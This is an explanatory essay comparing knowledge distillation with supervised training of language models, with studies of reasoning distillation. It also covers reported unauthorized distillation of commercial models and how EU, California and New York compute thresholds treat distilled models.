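Experiments by Lu and Liu allow a rough check on other data. They compared students at equal tokens and did not count the teacher's compute, but they also trained supervised models of the student's size for longer. Training their student on 50 billion tokens takes 5.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and running an 8-billion-parameter teacher adds 8 × 10²⁰. The best of these teachers improved the student's in-domain perplexity by 4.3%. Supervised training on 100 billion tokens takes less compute than the student and teacher combined, and it improved perplexity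 by about 8%, from 12.2 to 11.2.

Distillation and supervised training are closer when the teacher is the same size as the student, which adds only a third to the student's training compute. Such a teacher, trained on 300 billion tokens, improved the student's perplexity by 3.3%, to about 11.8. The same compute would allow supervised training on 67 billion tokens, and interpolating between Lu and Liu's runs at 50 and 80 billion gives nearly the same perplexity. On the downstream benchmarks, the distilled student did about as well as the supervised model trained on 80 billion tokens, a slight advantage for distillation. These figures support the advice to use a small, overtrained teacher when its inference compute is counted. They also show that distillation can beat supervised training on the same number of tokens but do worse with the same compute.

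### Long training in vision and on scarce text

In contrast, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) argued in *Knowledge distillation* that distilling image classifiers works best when the student trains for far longer than usual. They distilled a large classifier into ResNet-50, a standard network that takes about a tenth of the compute to run. After 9,600 passes over ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labeled images, the student reached 82.8% accuracy, 0.2 points below its teacher and 2.2 points above the best previously published ResNet-50.

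The experiments also used four smaller collections, with between 1,020 and about 76,000 training images. The student eventually matched the teacher on all of them, and clearly beat the same network trained on the original labels. It did not overfit (fit the training examples at the expense of new ones) even after a million passes through the training data.

The method depended on showing teacher and student the same randomly cropped and blended images, which gave the student new examples on every pass. When the team computed the teacher's answers only once per image, the ImageNet student began to overfit after 600 passes. Storing the teacher's outputs is safer for language models because the text stays the same, so each output matches the student's input.

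Busbridge and colleagues agree with Beyer and colleagues that longer distillation improves the student, but not that it beats supervised training in the long run. They find that the two methods perform equally with an ideal teacher and that supervised training does better with any other. They are unsure why the findings differ, but suggest it may be because Beyer and colleagues repeated a small amount of data many times, worked with images, had far fewer possible answers for each example and used different network designs.

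The amount of data is the most convincing of these explanations. Supervised training on 1,020 labeled images soon stops improving the model, while a teacher can label endless variations of them. In the Apple experiments, by contrast, the supervised model had plenty of text. The two groups may disagree more about how strong the supervised alternative is than about distillation.

A later experiment with language models supports this explanation. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens of web text, with no limit on compute. With the usual settings, too many passes or too many parameters eventually made the loss rise. Much stronger weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, stopped the loss from rising as models grew. The best 300-million-parameter model then reached a loss of 3.57, and the fitted curve implied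 that even an infinitely large model would not get below 3.43.

The Stanford team next trained eight 300-million-parameter models separately and averaged their logits, which lowered the loss to 3.32. They then distilled this ensemble into one new 300-million-parameter student, using sequence-level distillation on a mixture of generated and real text. The student reached a loss of 3.36, keeping most of the ensemble's advantage while needing an eighth of the compute to run. This was lower than the supervised recipe could reach at any model size. Even a single 300-million-parameter teacher produced a student of the same size with a loss of about 3.43.

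These comparisons would favor distillation even if they included all the compute used to train and run the teachers, because extra compute does not bring the supervised recipe down to 3.36. This is the reverse of the Apple result. When text is scarce, fitting it as closely as possible is no longer the best way to predict new text, so the argument that training through a teacher cannot help no longer applies. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) accordingly groups distillation with other ways of using more compute to make up for limited data.

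It is unclear how soon this matters for large models. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3% while pretraining compute quadruples. But 200 million tokens is less than 1/400 of the text available to the student models in Apple's study.

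## What the law implies for the spread of capabilities and for compute rules

Busbridge and colleagues trained every student on the teacher's full probability distribution at each token. Anyone who has the teacher's weights can do the same, but a customer of a commercial model usually sees only the text it generates. How far the scaling law applies to people without the weights depends on how much worse a student performs when it learns from generated text instead of full distributions.

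### Learning from less than the full distribution

In the earlier example, the teacher had to continue "She poured the coffee into the". A student could receive the teacher's answer in any of these forms:

| Target | cup | mug | sink | moon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Two most likely tokens, rescaled | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Most likely token only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
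| One sampled token | 1 in 55% of cases | 1 in 35% | 1 in 9% | 1 in 1% |

A student trained on only the two most likely tokens learns that "sink" never comes next, and is penalized heavily whenever real text continues that way. This is probably why keeping only the top 128 tokens hurt Apple's students. Mixing in the actual next token repaired nearly all of the damage, probably because real text contains the unlikely tokens that truncation removes. A student trained on the most likely token alone learns that "cup" is certain, and Busbridge and colleagues found that such students became overconfident.

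Sampled text doesn't have this bias if the provider samples at a temperature of 1. Over many similar sentences, the student sees "cup" 55% of the time and "moon" 1% of the time, so on average it learns the teacher's distribution. But each position gives the student only one noisy example of the next word, as ordinary text does. The student therefore gains mainly if the teacher's text is better than its other available training text, or covers things people rarely write down. This makes the Apple team's estimates of compute savings a poor guide to copying a model through its text.

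### Teachers of reasoning

People rarely write down their step-by-step reasoning. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, researchers at Zhejiang University and the video company Kuaishou studied 25 teacher-student pairs of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a mathematics expert at each size with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. The experts then scored solutions written by students that had not had this training. In every run, the students' accuracy on about 6,300 held-out problems rose steadily at first, but in many it later leveled off or fell.

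The 14-billion-parameter student peaked at 77.7% with the smallest teacher and 87.3% with the largest. For smaller students, a larger teacher helped only up to about the student's own size. The 3-billion-parameter student, for example, did best with a teacher as large as itself. This limit is approximate, since the 0.5-billion-parameter student did best with the 3-billion-parameter teacher, scoring 40.8%, compared with 39.0% with the 7-billion-parameter teacher and 37.7% with the largest. The test has enough problems that their selection probably doesn't explain a three-point drop, but the team trained each student-teacher pair only once.

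The team fitted its own scaling law to the peaks:

student's error = 0.97 × N_S^(−0.30) × N_T^(0.27) × (teacher's error)^0.95

Here the error is the share of problems answered wrongly, and sizes are in billions of parameters. If the teacher is larger than the student, the formula uses the student's size in place of the teacher's. Suppose a 3-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter teacher both score 70%. A 14-billion-parameter student would peak at about 81% with the smaller teacher and 76% with the larger. In the Apple equation, however, equally good teachers produce equally good students whatever the teachers' sizes. The evidence for this difference is thin because score and size rose almost together among the original teachers. The team could separate their effects only by adding five runs whose teachers were themselves distilled models.

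Students taught by an expert of their own size scored within half a percentage point of what they reached through direct reinforcement learning. Same-size experts were also the best teachers for the 3-billion and 14-billion-parameter students. For these two, distillation could therefore replace reinforcement learning but did not noticeably improve on it. Similarly, distillation and supervised training have the same lower limit on loss in the Apple equation.

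This method requires the teacher's probability for every token the student writes. A customer who sees only text has to train on the teacher's written reasoning, and the evidence for that approach is less encouraging. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* repeated earlier experiments on mathematics and added a comparison they lacked, with each student's score before distillation. In most cases, training on the teacher's reasoning made the student worse. The students were recent models that could already reason fairly well, and the researchers could not establish why they got worse.

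The team then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers outscored the students by more than 30 percentage points on average. Each teacher contributed every example it had solved correctly. With teachers of 14 and 72 billion parameters, distillation consistently helped on 11 tasks. Eight of those showed signs of a capacity gap, in which the weaker teacher was better for the smallest students but its advantage shrank or reversed for larger ones. When the teachers differed in how long they reasoned, only two of ten tasks showed this pattern.

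The capacity gap is therefore common in one of the two settings, but the weaker teacher is seldom the right choice when the teachers' scores differ greatly on a task. In those cases, the stronger teacher's students were as good or better, mainly because it solved more problems and so supplied more examples, not because it explained them better. The test sets were small, and most results came from a single run.

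### What an outsider gains

A company that copies a commercial model resembles the developer in Apple's "teacher exists" scenarios. Someone else has trained the teacher and runs it, so the copier pays for access and uses its own compute only to train the student.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models without permission. The company counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, the use of software tools and reasoning over many steps. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests it was not worried about a teacher being too strong.

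Anthropic argued that these developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It also argued that this copying strengthens the case for restricting chip exports, because large-scale distillation needs advanced chips too.

In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, doubted that distillation was "a crucial factor" in what the Chinese developers achieved after pretraining. A teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse, and large-scale reinforcement learning requires the developer's own model to generate most of the text. Lambert estimated that the campaigns produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is a lot for post-training, where one of Olmo 3's datasets had 20 billion tokens. Lambert thought it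 could meaningfully improve a model but considered DeepSeek's share negligible.

Lambert's total depends on a guess about the length of an exchange, and Anthropic's traffic counts are not enough to support its claim about dependence. Comparing the same model trained with and without the copied data would show how much it depends on that data, but neither side had such a comparison. Lambert's total is only 1–3% of the 15 trillion tokens that developers have used to pretrain some small models, so a copier still needs a capable model of its own to start from.

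Later tests by the American companies suggest that the kind of text matters as much as the amount. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports Anthropic's results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. A student trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4%, and one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. OpenAI also found that students learned more from exact reasoning than from summaries in coding and defensive security, according to O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. Hiding the full reasoning therefore makes copying less effective, but we can't tell how much the students learned from the summaries without their scores before training.

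In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* estimated from early evidence that new safeguards had cut harvested data by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company describing a 10- to 100-fold drop in extracted reasoning tokens. The estimate therefore doesn't cover the finished answers that every customer receives, and Anthropic can measure only the extraction it detects. OpenAI had also disrupted a distillation campaign against its own models, which OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* traces back to early July.

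In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued an advisory accusing six Chinese firms of industrial-scale distillation. China's foreign ministry called the claims smears (Stan, 2026, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*). China's commerce ministry called them groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry also described distillation as a common and neutral technique and pointed out that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models.

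Anthropic agrees that distillation is common and legitimate, and uses it itself, but objects to using a model without permission. In defending the technique, the ministry does not address that objection. Permission makes no difference to the spread of capabilities, however, because a student learns the same thing from the same text either way. It can also learn from openly available models whose developers allow it.

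### What compute thresholds count

Some AI laws use training compute to decide which models need extra oversight. Distillation complicates the count because much of the compute used to produce a student goes into training and running its teacher.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOPs. The model's developer must then assess and reduce those risks. The European Commission issued guidelines on how to count this compute in July 2025. They are not legally binding, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

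Under the guidelines, developers must include the compute used to generate synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. In the Apple accounting, this is teacher inference. The teacher's training compute can also count, because a distilled model's total includes the compute used to create the original model, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The article applies this to a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOPs, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. If the same method applies at 10²⁵ FLOPs, any student of a teacher above that threshold would also be above it, however small the student.

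California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The definition contains nothing on distillation or synthetic data. A student that starts from random parameters is not a modified version of its teacher, so on a plain reading the teacher's compute does not count toward the student's total.

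New York's legislature explicitly included distilled models in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as models distilled from them if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments to bring it closer to California's, so the current law may differ from the June version.

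| Rule | Threshold | Generating synthetic data | Training the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Commission's guidelines | 10²⁵ FLOPs for presumed systemic risk | Counts | Counts in the 10²³ test for a general-purpose model |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | No explicit rule | Not added to the count, but a separate $5 million test covers distilled models |

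### Does distillation undermine the thresholds?

A common worry is that a developer could distill a powerful model into one that is nearly as capable but stays under the legal threshold. Busbridge and colleagues do not discuss regulation, so any conclusion about this based on their equation is an inference.

The worry is partly justified, because a student's own training compute understates the compute used to produce it. For the 1.82-billion-parameter student in the earlier example, the total including its teacher was about 20 times the student's own training compute. But supervised training would have reached the same loss with 2.2 times the student's own compute. If a compute threshold is meant to stand in for capability, counting all of the teacher's compute overstates this student's capability much more than ignoring the teacher understates it.

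The largest compute saving the Apple team reported was a factor of three. If a factor of two to three also held for much larger models, a student trained with 3 to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs could match a supervised model at the EU threshold. This would be a limited loophole, which a lower threshold for distilled models could close. However, this calculation extrapolates to thousands of times the compute of a typical Apple experiment, so the factor could be quite different.

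The floor on loss that distillation shares with supervised training limits the loophole further. At the Chinchilla ratio, 10²⁵ FLOPs would train a model with about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens, and the supervised scaling law predicts a loss of about 1.61 for it. With unlimited text, which makes the law's data penalty zero, a model would still need about 67 billion parameters to reach that loss. If the floor is the same for both methods, no teacher could get a smaller student to that loss. The exact number is unreliable because it extrapolates far beyond the data, and it would change with better training text. But it suggests that distillation cannot fit all the abilities of a model at the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold into one that runs on a phone.

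The argument from the shared loss floor is much weaker for particular skills. The equation predicts average loss on web text, and a model can become much better at programming while that average hardly changes. Also, distillation and supervised training share a floor only when supervised training has plenty of suitable text, and detailed records of expert reasoning are scarce.

Teaching such skills takes little compute by legal standards. Training an existing 100-billion-parameter model on 400 billion tokens copied from a teacher, the upper end of Lambert's estimate, takes 2.4 × 10²³ FLOPs. If the teacher uses a trillion parameters for each token, generating the text takes another 8 × 10²³ FLOPs. The total is about a tenth of the EU threshold, so counting the compute used to generate synthetic data would rarely change a model's legal status. Training on full reasoning rather than summaries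 made a difference of 8.6 percentage points in Anthropic's test, but it would barely change the compute counted toward a threshold.

The EU guidelines' rule on modifying existing models probably wouldn't cover this developer either. Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If the original is a systemic-risk model and its compute is unknown, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOPs, roughly 14 times the compute used to train the student in this example.

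Adding the teacher's training compute to the student's total would catch these cases, but the rule would be hard to apply. A developer who copies a commercial teacher usually doesn't know how much compute went into it, and one who copied it without permission has good reason to hide having done so. Regulators would also have to decide how much of a teacher's text a model must be trained on to count as its student. Otherwise, a model trained on a few thousand generated answers would have all of the teacher's compute added to its total.

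In the EU, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk even if its compute is below 10²⁵ FLOPs. For a distilled model with dangerous skills, that power is likely to matter more than how regulators divide up the FLOPs, provided that someone tests the model and finds those skills.
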